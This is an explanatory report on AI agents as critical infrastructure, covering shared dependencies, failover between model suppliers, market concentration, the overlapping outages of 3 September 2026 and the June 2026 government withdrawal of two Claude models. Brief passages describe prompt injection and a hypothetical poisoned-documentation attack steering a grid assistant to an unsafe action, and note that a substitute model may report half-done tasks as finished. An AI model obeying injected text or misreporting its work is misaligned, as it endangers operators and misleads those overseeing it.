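# AI agents as critical infrastructure: dependency and single points of failure in software and cyber systems

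## What makes an AI agent critical, and how shared dependencies fail

An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions with software tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has given it. Organisations use agents to write and review code, sort incoming bug reports, change settings on live computer systems and look for security flaws. Most of these agents run on models from a few companies, so a fault at one supplier can reach many organisations that have nothing else in common. Whether agents have become infrastructure, as power stations and telephone exchanges are, depends on which services would stop working if the agents failed.

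*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, identifies three features that agents add to their underlying language models. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and revises them as it learns more. It can use information tools and other AI systems. It also acts directly on the outside world, for instance by starting a transaction or making a payment. An agent can therefore fail by stopping, or by carrying on and doing something nobody expected.

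### The layers under an agent

When a coding agent fixes a bug, the software that runs the agent, often called the orchestration layer, packs the bug report and some of the code into a request. It sends the request to a model gateway, a program that forwards requests to one or more AI models and usually holds their access keys. The model runs on rented machines in a cloud provider's data centre and returns a proposed action, such as "open this file" or "run these tests". The orchestration layer carries out the action using the agent's tools and permissions, adds the result to the next request, and repeats the cycle, perhaps a hundred times, until the model returns a finished change. The change then enters the release pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and publish software.

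Each layer carries a different risk. When a cloud region fails, everything above it halts. A stolen gateway key can give an attacker access to accounts at several model suppliers. A model update can cause silent degradation, in which the agent keeps responding normally but its output gets worse. Tools expose the agent to prompt injection. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Permissions set the blast radius, which is the amount of damage one error or stolen credential can do. The blast radius is much larger for an agent that can delete a production database than for one that can only propose changes.

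*SoK*, a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), gives a longer list of dependencies: data sources, model weights, orchestration libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in this stack can expose organisations that are otherwise independent. The stack is a special case of the software supply chain, which is the code, tools, accounts and services through which software reaches its users. Some organisations do not know that they depend on it, because their staff use AI tools without approval or record, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

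New layers also keep appearing. In October 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, launched Copilot Fusion. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), the service picks a model, or a mix of models, for each step of a coding task, based on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use the task needs. A customer of such a service depends less on any one model and more on the service that selects them.

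### Critical in law and critical in fact

US law defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause. The definition in the US Code, as published by govinfo, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* traces this definition to a 2001 act. Because the definition covers virtual systems and assets, it can include software.

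Under the European Union's *CER directive* (2022), infrastructure is critical if it is "necessary for the provision of an essential service", a definition quoted in *Critical infrastructure*, a page on the website of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). Legal duties, however, fall on "critical entities", and an organisation becomes one only when a member state identifies it as belonging to a category in the directive's annex.

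Such a decision gives little information about any particular component. A component is load-bearing if losing it would stop an important service because no substitute could take over in time. An electricity company with every legal designation may use an agent to summarise meetings, and losing that agent would not affect the control room, while the agent that screens updates to a program half the country's pharmacies rely on may belong to a small software firm with no legal status.

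An AI agent is critical if a service that depends on it would stop before a substitute could take over. For example, an agent is critical if its service can run for only eight hours without it and a substitute needs two days to handle the necessary volume, but not if the substitute needs an hour. British financial regulators already ask firms for a figure similar to the eight hours in this example. It is called an impact tolerance, and it is the longest or largest disruption to a service that the firm has decided it can accept.

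How critical an agent is depends more on its use than on the product. A team that loses the agent drafting its new features can usually wait a week, though the features will ship late. If the same agent is in charge of emergency security patches at a company whose engineers no longer know the code, the company may be able to wait only an afternoon. The agent's replacement might be another supplier's model, simpler software such as a fixed set of filtering rules, or people. Any such planned arrangement is a fallback, and automatic switching to another component or supplier is failover. Engineers use the word "substitutability" for how quickly and how fully the replacement can take over. Completeness matters as much as speed, because a person who can sort one bug report can't replace an agent that sorts ten thousand a day.

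The test does not work well when an agent gets worse without anyone noticing, because the service may use up its eight hours before the first complaint arrives.

### Common causes and cascades

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone is enough to stop a whole system. Two other patterns, which people often confuse, involve several components. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a weakness or a dependency, as when an outage in one cloud region takes down two AI services that rely on it. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail, as when one AI service goes down, its customers switch to a rival, and the extra traffic brings the rival down too.

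The difference matters to insurers because it determines how many policies pay out at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, classifies dependence on a few model providers, application developers and tools as single points of failure. It puts correlated losses, where one outside trigger hits otherwise independent customers, in a separate group. A court ruling that widens the liability of everyone who deploys AI could cause such losses without any machine breaking. So could the release of a new model, even one without flaws. The paper's example is Anthropic's Mythos, whose release changed the risks for everyone because agents had gained new capabilities. The last group is miscoordination, conflict and collusion among agents.

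When two AI services go down within the same hour, they may share a cloud region, one may have overloaded the other, or a surge of demand, from a news event or a school term, may have hit both. It may also be chance, since services with a few outages a month will sometimes overlap. All four explanations produce the same pair of dips on a status chart, so correlation alone does not show a cascade. Evidence for a cascade would include the order of events, a traceable link such as a jump in redirected requests, and some reason to think the second service would have stayed up if the first had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that an initiating failure and its spread each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway.

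Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical cascade, in which each failure causes the next. A company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI assistant to triage incidents. An attacker corrupts documentation that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other automated tools pick up the same wrong information and slow the recovery. If ten grid operators had made the same mistake on the same morning because they all used the corrupted source, that would have been a common-cause failure, even if it then set off cascades.

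An operator needs suppliers that do not share the same weakness to withstand a common-cause failure. Containing a cascade requires spare capacity, limits on how fast load can move, and barriers between systems. Failover helps with common-cause failures but can make a cascade worse.

### What a second supplier buys

Suppose an AI supplier is down a fraction q = 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. An organisation that can switch between two such suppliers loses service only when both are down. If their failures are independent, that happens q² = 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

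The independence is doing nearly all the work. Suppose that a share β of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that takes out both at once. That part contributes βq. The rest, (1−β)q for each supplier, is still independent and overlaps only by chance, so it contributes its square. Both are down for about

βq + ((1−β)q)²

of the time. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. With β at 0.1, so that one tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, the first term is 0.0005 and the second about 0.00002. The total comes to about 4.6 hours a year, roughly twenty times the figure for independent suppliers.

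| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both suppliers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 0.5% | 26 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

Even when β is only as large as q, here 0.5%, the shared cause accounts for as much joint downtime as chance does. Adding a third supplier with the same exposure hardly helps, because it reduces the chance term to almost nothing but does not change βq. Joint downtime falls only from 4.6 hours to 4.4.

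These round numbers are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the switch is instant and that the remaining supplier can handle the whole load. It counts only outages, so it leaves out cases where both models are running but give wrong answers. Researchers measure that overlap in errors separately.

Attackers make shared dependencies more dangerous because they choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models many financial institutions whose agents all call one cloud region or one model supplier. That shared point becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it, and past a threshold a rational attacker concentrates there. Systemic risk then rises as reliance becomes more concentrated, instead of averaging out. The monograph presents its parameters as illustrative, but the model's structure implies that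 β depends partly on popularity, because attackers have more reason to target two suppliers' common cloud or gateway when it has more customers.

A second model supplier also does nothing for the reliability of the other layers. If an agent needs five layers that fail independently and are each down 0.5% of the time, the agent is unavailable about 2.5% of the time, or nine days a year. A perfect duplicate of the model layer would reduce that only to a little over seven days. If both models share one gateway and one set of keys, a problem with the gateway or the keys can still cut the agent off from both.

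### How far reliance has gone

Nobody has measured what share of the world's code agents write. Several organisations have measured something nearby, and most of them sell AI tools.

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on platform activity. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project can review before accepting it. More than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million requests, about six times the March number. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it benefits from this growth, though the count comes from its logs rather than opinion. The count doesn't measure whether the software was good or whether anyone used it.

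Developers' own estimates are similar. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professionals surveyed between May and July reported that agents had fully written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month. About 22% relied on agents for more than four fifths of their code. JetBrains sells programming tools too. Its three averages (47% by agents, 38% with some AI help, 27% by hand) add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and the analysts used the midpoints, so the 47% could be off by several points. Much of the world's low-level software is written in C and C++, and programmers using those languages still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

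Google, which also sells the models in question, reports a higher figure that measures something different. In April it said that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this covers only one company's new code.

Academic researchers with no product to sell look for traces that agents leave in public projects. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found them in between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects by 21 February 2026, with most of the adoption between March and October 2025. A follow-up on newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found agents ubiquitous in its sample and many projects almost entirely agent-built, even though much agent activity still escapes detection. New projects should rely on agents most, but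 they also have the fewest dependents. AI World (2026) is more relevant to infrastructure because it examined a million repositories of critical open-source software. It found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

A firm that lost its coding agents would also probably lose less finished software than the agents' share of its code suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output because human review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A firm whose agents also review code is less limited by human review, so it has more to lose if those agents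 fail.

There are few suppliers, though the leader depends on the layer. The most widely repeated market shares come from *2026* (2026), a report on AI in business by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It gives Anthropic 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as the newswire 财联社 notes in the headline of *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), so it benefits from a ranking with Anthropic on top. The estimates rest on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, which the polling firm Morning Consult conducted in September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) in China's National Business Daily. 财联社 reports that the respondents were responsible for a little over $4 billion of AI spending, while Menlo estimates the whole market at $177 billion.

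Other measures give different results. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports a survey by the news outlet VentureBeat in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building and running agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. Amplifying (2026) counted publicly visible work by 22 coding agents up to 24 August and attributed 77% of it to Anthropic's Claude Code. This may overstate Claude Code's share, because it signs its work by default, while tools inside a programmer's editor often leave the programmer's name on it. An organisation might well buy its model from one of these companies and its agent platform from another, in which case it needs both services to be running.

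Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious alternative to a closed supplier. In Menlo's figures, they account for 19% of usage and 4% of spending. Spending on them is also concentrated, with 61% going to one family, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But a customer who has already downloaded a model can keep running it when its developer has an outage, so concentration harms availability less than it would among closed models. A flaw in the model itself would still reach everyone who uses it.

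Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentages. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Menlo's shares give 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and the remaining 5% can add at most 25. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market is about as concentrated as one with two and a half suppliers of equal size. The index describes concentration risk, which arises when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, but it does not measure substitutability, or how easily customers can switch. A market of two suppliers whose customers can switch in a minute may be safer than a market of ten whose customers are locked in.

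Reliance is also uneven among customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, which mainly cover Ramp's own clients. In these data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Those firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. These figures suggest that an agent outage would be a nuisance for most companies but could stop much of the work at a small group of them. Spending data alone don't show whether any hospitals or payment systems depend on that group.

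### Three views of the problem

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI changes the structure of infrastructure risk. Operators used to secure their systems assuming that components behaved within known bounds, networks were separate and people had time to decide. Agents weaken all of these assumptions at once. They also create links between organisations that have no physical connection, since two utilities may share a model, an update channel or a source of documents. Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. Regulation is based on the assumption that the person responsible for an activity understands and controls it, but with agents much of the knowledge and control sits further up the supply chain. Reed and colleagues therefore think existing governance cannot simply be copied. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and agents, funded their work, but their argument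 moves some responsibility from users towards developers and deployers, which does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

On the second view, this is a familiar kind of supplier concentration. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) compares it to dependence on a few cloud companies. Each firm makes a reasonable choice of supplier but cannot see how many others have made the same choice, and together they become vulnerable to a single failure. British rules already allow the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the paper recommends extending these rules to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* supports the same remedy from its model of attackers. A bank cannot protect a supplier it shares with a hundred other banks, so somebody has to supervise the supplier. If this view is right, the hard part is getting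 suppliers designated and the tests run, and a separate legal category for agents would add little.

The remaining view is that agents make systems less fragile overall. Even writers who worry about AI accept part of this. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that AI can help essential services detect and respond to disruption, and Thapa and colleagues list new means of defence as well as of attack, though neither paper goes as far as the full claim. Total downtime is the number of failures multiplied by their average length. If agents cut the average repair from an hour to twenty minutes, total downtime would fall by a third even if failures doubled. Supporters can also cite AI World's finding that maintainers of critical open-source projects have been rejecting a smaller share of agents' contributions as the volume has grown. But an agent can shorten an outage only if it keeps running during it,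 which depends on whether it shares dependencies with the system that failed.

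## The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, US time. Outages at any one of them are common, as Walker (2026) noted at the time in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but a simultaneous outage of all three was unusual. Many organisations keep a second AI supplier as a backup, but for part of that morning the backup was failing too.

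### What failed, and when

All times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. The first failure was at Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 5 returned more errors than usual from 12:37 to 12:56, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status entries.

The main incident came half an hour later. Anthropic began investigating at 13:26 and identified a cause at 13:41, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), another copy of the entries. At 13:50 Anthropic named seven affected models: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. By 15:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had problems. The errors stopped at 16:16, and Anthropic closed the entry at 16:23. The failure affected Claude's website, its API, the office agent Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code, according to Xinhua's *Major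 U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

WIRED reported, citing SpaceXAI's status page, that Grok was down from 13:30 to 17:05. The outage spread to products built on Grok. The programming tool Cursor warned that its Grok models, cloud agents and review agents were running badly (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*).

The times of OpenAI's outage are less clear. The company told WIRED that a routing error made ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unavailable to some users from about 14:43, and that it had a fix in place by about 15:17. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives the same times. But Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the investigation as starting at 14:58, the mitigation at 15:50 and the end at 16:55. Xinhua's explanation is that OpenAI recorded a second period of errors after the first.

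| Service | Start | End | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 13:26 | 16:16 | Seven models, on the website, API, Cowork and Claude Code |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | Web, mobile, API and the version inside X |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the routing error, 16:55 for the last errors | Access for some users |
| Gemini | None confirmed | None confirmed | User reports only |

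The length of the triple outage depends on which OpenAI times one uses. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives 93 minutes, from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16. If OpenAI's serious trouble ended with its fix at 15:17, all three were down together for 34 minutes.

Google's Gemini probably stayed up. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Google's Cloud Service Health history has no Gemini event for that day. The outage tracker Downdetector received about 500 complaints about Gemini and more than 35,000 about ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Some of the 500 may have come from people who could not reach one chatbot and assumed that all of them were down. Better evidence comes from APIYI, a gateway that sends customers' requests to all four suppliers. At 15:55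 it told customers that Claude and Grok were failing, Gemini was unaffected and OpenAI's API was "largely normal" (*Claude models are temporarily unavailable due to a provider-side incident*, 2026). So a programmer using Codex could have been stuck while software calling OpenAI's models directly kept working.

### Three possible explanations

The earliest coverage gave no causes, but by the next day each company had given a brief one. OpenAI blamed the routing error. Anthropic's spokesperson blamed an "infrastructure issue" in a statement to Gizmodo for *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*. SpaceXAI said its Memphis compute center had suffered an outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and no company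 linked its failure to another's.

If a shared cloud or network layer broke, the services that relied on it should have started failing within minutes of each other, as Claude and Grok did. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer, SpaceXAI. It pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus, in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It planned to use those machines to answer subscribers' requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Losing them could therefore interrupt Claude immediately.

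This account has gaps. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that building should have hit Claude and spared Grok, so the failure must also have reached machines that serve Grok. SpaceXAI may also have meant a partner other than Anthropic, such as Google, which rents SpaceX capacity for $920 million a month, according to Bloomberg reporting repeated in Techyes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026). Anthropic did not blame a cloud provider on 3 September, although Notebookcheck points out that it had openly blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different incident on 28 August.

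A failure in shared infrastructure seems an unlikely cause of OpenAI's outage, which began more than an hour after the others and which OpenAI attributed to a fault in its own routing. Some coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no such event in Azure's published history. According to WIRED, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services reported no outages that day.

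The delay before ChatGPT failed looks more like a cascade, in which users displaced from Claude and Grok overloaded it, but the recovery fits this explanation less well. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* raises the possibility of a cascade. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports a partial precedent from June 2024, when the AI search engine Perplexity showed an over-capacity message while ChatGPT was down. In an overload, errors would rise after a lag, then subside once the first service returned and the extra users left. But OpenAI fixed its routing error at 15:17, when Grok and some Claude models were still down and displaced users still needed an alternative. OpenAI's API, which would have received requests from software that switches providers automatically, was largely normal at 15:55. Gemini should have received a similar surge,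 but Google recorded no incident. A surge could still have triggered OpenAI's routing error, and only the company's traffic records could rule that out.

If the outages overlapped by coincidence, they could have come in any order and at any spacing, and such overlaps should happen about as often as the services' normal failure rates imply. Those rates are high. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counted 55 incidents at Anthropic, lasting 282 hours in total, and 23 at OpenAI, lasting 80 hours. February has 672 hours, so Anthropic had an incident open roughly 42% of the time and OpenAI 12%. If the two were independent, both would have had one open for about 5% of the month, or 34 hours. Most of the incidents were small. The uptime figures that Notebookcheck collected, 99.4% for Claude's website and 99.64% for ChatGPT, imply less than three minutes of joint downtime by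 chance in 90 days. Those figures are incomplete, though, since OpenAI's page still showed 100% for Codex the day after the outage.

OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. At those rates, the chance of at least one starting in any given 3.7 hours, the time from Claude's first errors to Grok's recovery, is between 9% and 16%. The chance of one as disruptive as the ChatGPT outage is lower, but a separate OpenAI failure on the same morning would not be remarkable.

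The close timing of the Claude and Grok outages is harder to attribute to chance. If Grok has one serious outage a month and Claude has 16, the number of major Anthropic incidents IsDown counted in February, the chance that a Claude outage and a Grok outage would start within seven minutes of each other in a given month is about 1 in 200. Together with the rental contract and the apology, this makes it most likely that a common-cause failure in Memphis took down Claude and Grok, and that OpenAI's routing error was a separate event. Anthropic could settle whether Claude and Grok shared a cause by saying where its failed machines were.

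### Three outages with documented causes

In 2025 a shared layer failed three times in ways that its owner later explained in detail.

On 12 June, Google Cloud's Service Control, the program that checks each request against the customer's permissions and quotas, crashed around the world. Google's incident report traces the crash to new code that could not handle blank fields. A policy update containing blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the program crashed wherever it read them. In one large region, the restarting copies all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, which delayed recovery. Google's Gemini service for cloud customers was affected. OpenAI had problems with some login methods, and Cloudflare's Workers AI, which runs models for other companies, stopped processing requests because Cloudflare kept some essential data with Google.

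Amazon Web Services had an outage on 20 October. Two copies of a program that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, fell out of sync. The slower copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The faster copy's clean-up job then deleted the old set, and software in Amazon's northern Virginia region could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new machines for much of the day. Perplexity was among the services that went down.

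On 18 November, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had what its chief executive called its "worst outage since 2019". Lawler reported in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday's outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT* that the cause was a bad query in a system meant to limit bot traffic. After a change to database permissions, the query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the signs of bot traffic. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, causing that software to crash. ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, though nothing was wrong with their models.

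In all three cases, shops, games, banks or social networks failed alongside the AI services, and the supplier at fault acknowledged the problem the same day. Nothing similar happened outside AI on 3 September, which is further evidence against a general cloud or network failure. However, the effects of the Amazon outage spread from the database to new machines over several hours, so a late start like OpenAI's does not by itself prove a separate cause.

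### How failover between model suppliers works

Suppose a company's agent normally uses Claude Opus 5 through a model gateway, with OpenAI's API as the second supplier.

The gateway first has to detect the failure. It can send a small test request, called a health check, every few seconds, or it can track the share of real requests that fail. Waiting for the supplier's status page is slower. On 3 September, complaints on Downdetector rose before the official entries appeared, according to Notebookcheck. The gateway also needs to check each model separately. Sonnet 5 was not among the seven models in the main incident, so a gateway that tested each model might have switched to it and stayed with Anthropic.

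The gateway then retries failed requests, because many failures last only a moment. Agents need retries more than chatbots do because they make many requests in a row. If 5% of requests fail at random, the chance that a hundred in a row all succeed is 0.6%. With up to three attempts at each request, it rises to almost 99%. But retries also add load when a service is already failing. If the agent, the gateway and the supplier's software library each try three times, one request can turn into 27. Engineers therefore cap the number of attempts, lengthen the wait after each one and add a random delay, so that thousands of clients don't all retry in the same second. Google's restarting programs had no such random delay in June 2025.

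When too many requests fail, a circuit breaker stops the retries. For example, if half the requests in a minute fail, the gateway sends nothing more to Opus 5 for 30 seconds. While it waits, it sends urgent requests to OpenAI, using a separate access key. It then lets one request through to Opus 5 as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the gateway waits again.

Work that can wait goes into a queue, which prevents lost jobs but takes time to clear. If a company creates 100 jobs an hour and its supplier is down for three hours, 300 jobs pile up. If the supplier can then handle 125 jobs an hour, it clears only 25 old jobs an hour while keeping up with new ones, so the backlog lasts another 12 hours. A well-designed queue discards jobs that are no longer needed, such as a review of code that someone has since replaced.

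Switching to a second model supplier during an outage depends on that supplier having spare capacity. Suppliers cap how much each customer can send per minute, and a rarely used account may have a low cap. A company that wants its full capacity available in an emergency may have to pay for it all year.

### Why failover fails

On 3 September, whether a second supplier helped depended on which two suppliers a company used. A company that used Claude with Grok as its backup had neither from 13:30 to about 15:25, when most Claude models recovered. One that used Claude with OpenAI's API or Gemini as its backup probably kept working. Claude and Grok come from rival companies, and a customer would have had to read SpaceX's filing to learn how closely they were connected. Notebookcheck considers it nearly impossible to tell from outside where two suppliers share a dependency.

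Some customers instead reach the same model through two hosts. APIYI, for instance, offered OpenAI's models both directly and through Azure. If OpenAI's own routing fails, customers can switch hosts without changing how the agent behaves, but switching does not help if the model itself is faulty.

Health checks can also make an outage worse. During the Amazon outage, new machines were checked before their network settings had arrived, so they alternated between failing and passing. The checking system became overloaded, and automatic failover removed working capacity until Amazon's engineers disabled it.

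Switching to another supplier during an outage may work for one company but fail if many do it at once. Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, according to the Menlo Ventures figures described earlier. If spending roughly tracks traffic and every Anthropic customer moved at once, the other suppliers would have to carry 2.2 times their normal load. If they usually run at 80% of capacity, they have room for about a fifth of Anthropic's customers. Backup suppliers may stay up during an outage partly because so many companies have no automatic failover, which leaves capacity for those that do.

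Even with enough capacity, the replacement model may not perform the task properly. Developers adjust an agent's instructions over months to suit how one model calls tools, how much text it can take in, and when it pauses for approval. Another model may interpret the same instructions differently, call a tool with its arguments in the wrong format, or report a task as finished when it is only half done. Switching is riskiest in the middle of a task because the new model may repeat an action, which can do harm even though resending a request to a model usually doesn't. A model that takes over after 60 steps receives a record of what happened, but usually not the first model's hidden reasoning, which suppliers do not let customers move to a competitor. If the first model's last action was to start a database change and the record doesn't show whether it finished, the new model may start it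 again.

Products such as Claude Code and Codex also make switching harder, because each normally runs on its maker's own models and users have to move to another product with its own account, settings and permissions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, recommends a fallback that runs on separate infrastructure, that staff have tried beforehand and that requires no code changes. He considers a model on the company's own hardware the most independent choice, and good enough for much everyday work. Ticong suggests testing the fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their prompts or waiting for an engineer.

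## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by government order in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than eighteen days because the US government had restricted who could use them. The outages three months later, in September, were technical faults that engineers repaired within hours.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 lacks those classifiers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it only to the small group of customers who already had access to its predecessor for defensive security work (AWS, 2026).

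Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, which cites a customer's lawsuit. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening.

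On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

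### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one covered every foreign national.

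The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents, but it covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know each user's nationality, which it could not reliably check in real time. Checking was harder still for business customers, because a request from an agent carries the company's access key and does not identify the employee who started the job.

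R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls compliance by any narrower route "completely impossible". That is too strong as a general claim, since banks routinely verify identities, and two weeks later the government itself found it workable to control access by named organisation. But Anthropic could not have built such a system in 90 minutes. Froman pointed out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans were in theory permitted to use the models but could not access them.

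Lawyers disagree about whether the directive was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the technology, meaning the model's weights or source code. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts finished software, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. The provision that Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it is a poor basis for a ban on Canadians.

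Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

### How the shutdown reached customers

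Having access to a model through two hosts did not protect customers in June, because all the hosts lost the models together. At 9:26 pm Eastern time, four hours after the letter arrived, Amazon told cloud customers that it was revoking access to both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of the status notice. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day. The web-hosting company Netlify, which runs a model gateway, reported at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Sessions already under way ended, and new requests fell back to other models, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

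Incident logs recorded the interruption poorly. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) grades the event "minor", while Pingoru lists Amazon's part of it as major. Netlify closed its entry after two days, but the model stayed unavailable for another sixteen, so a company that judged suppliers by the length of their logged incidents would have missed most of the interruption.

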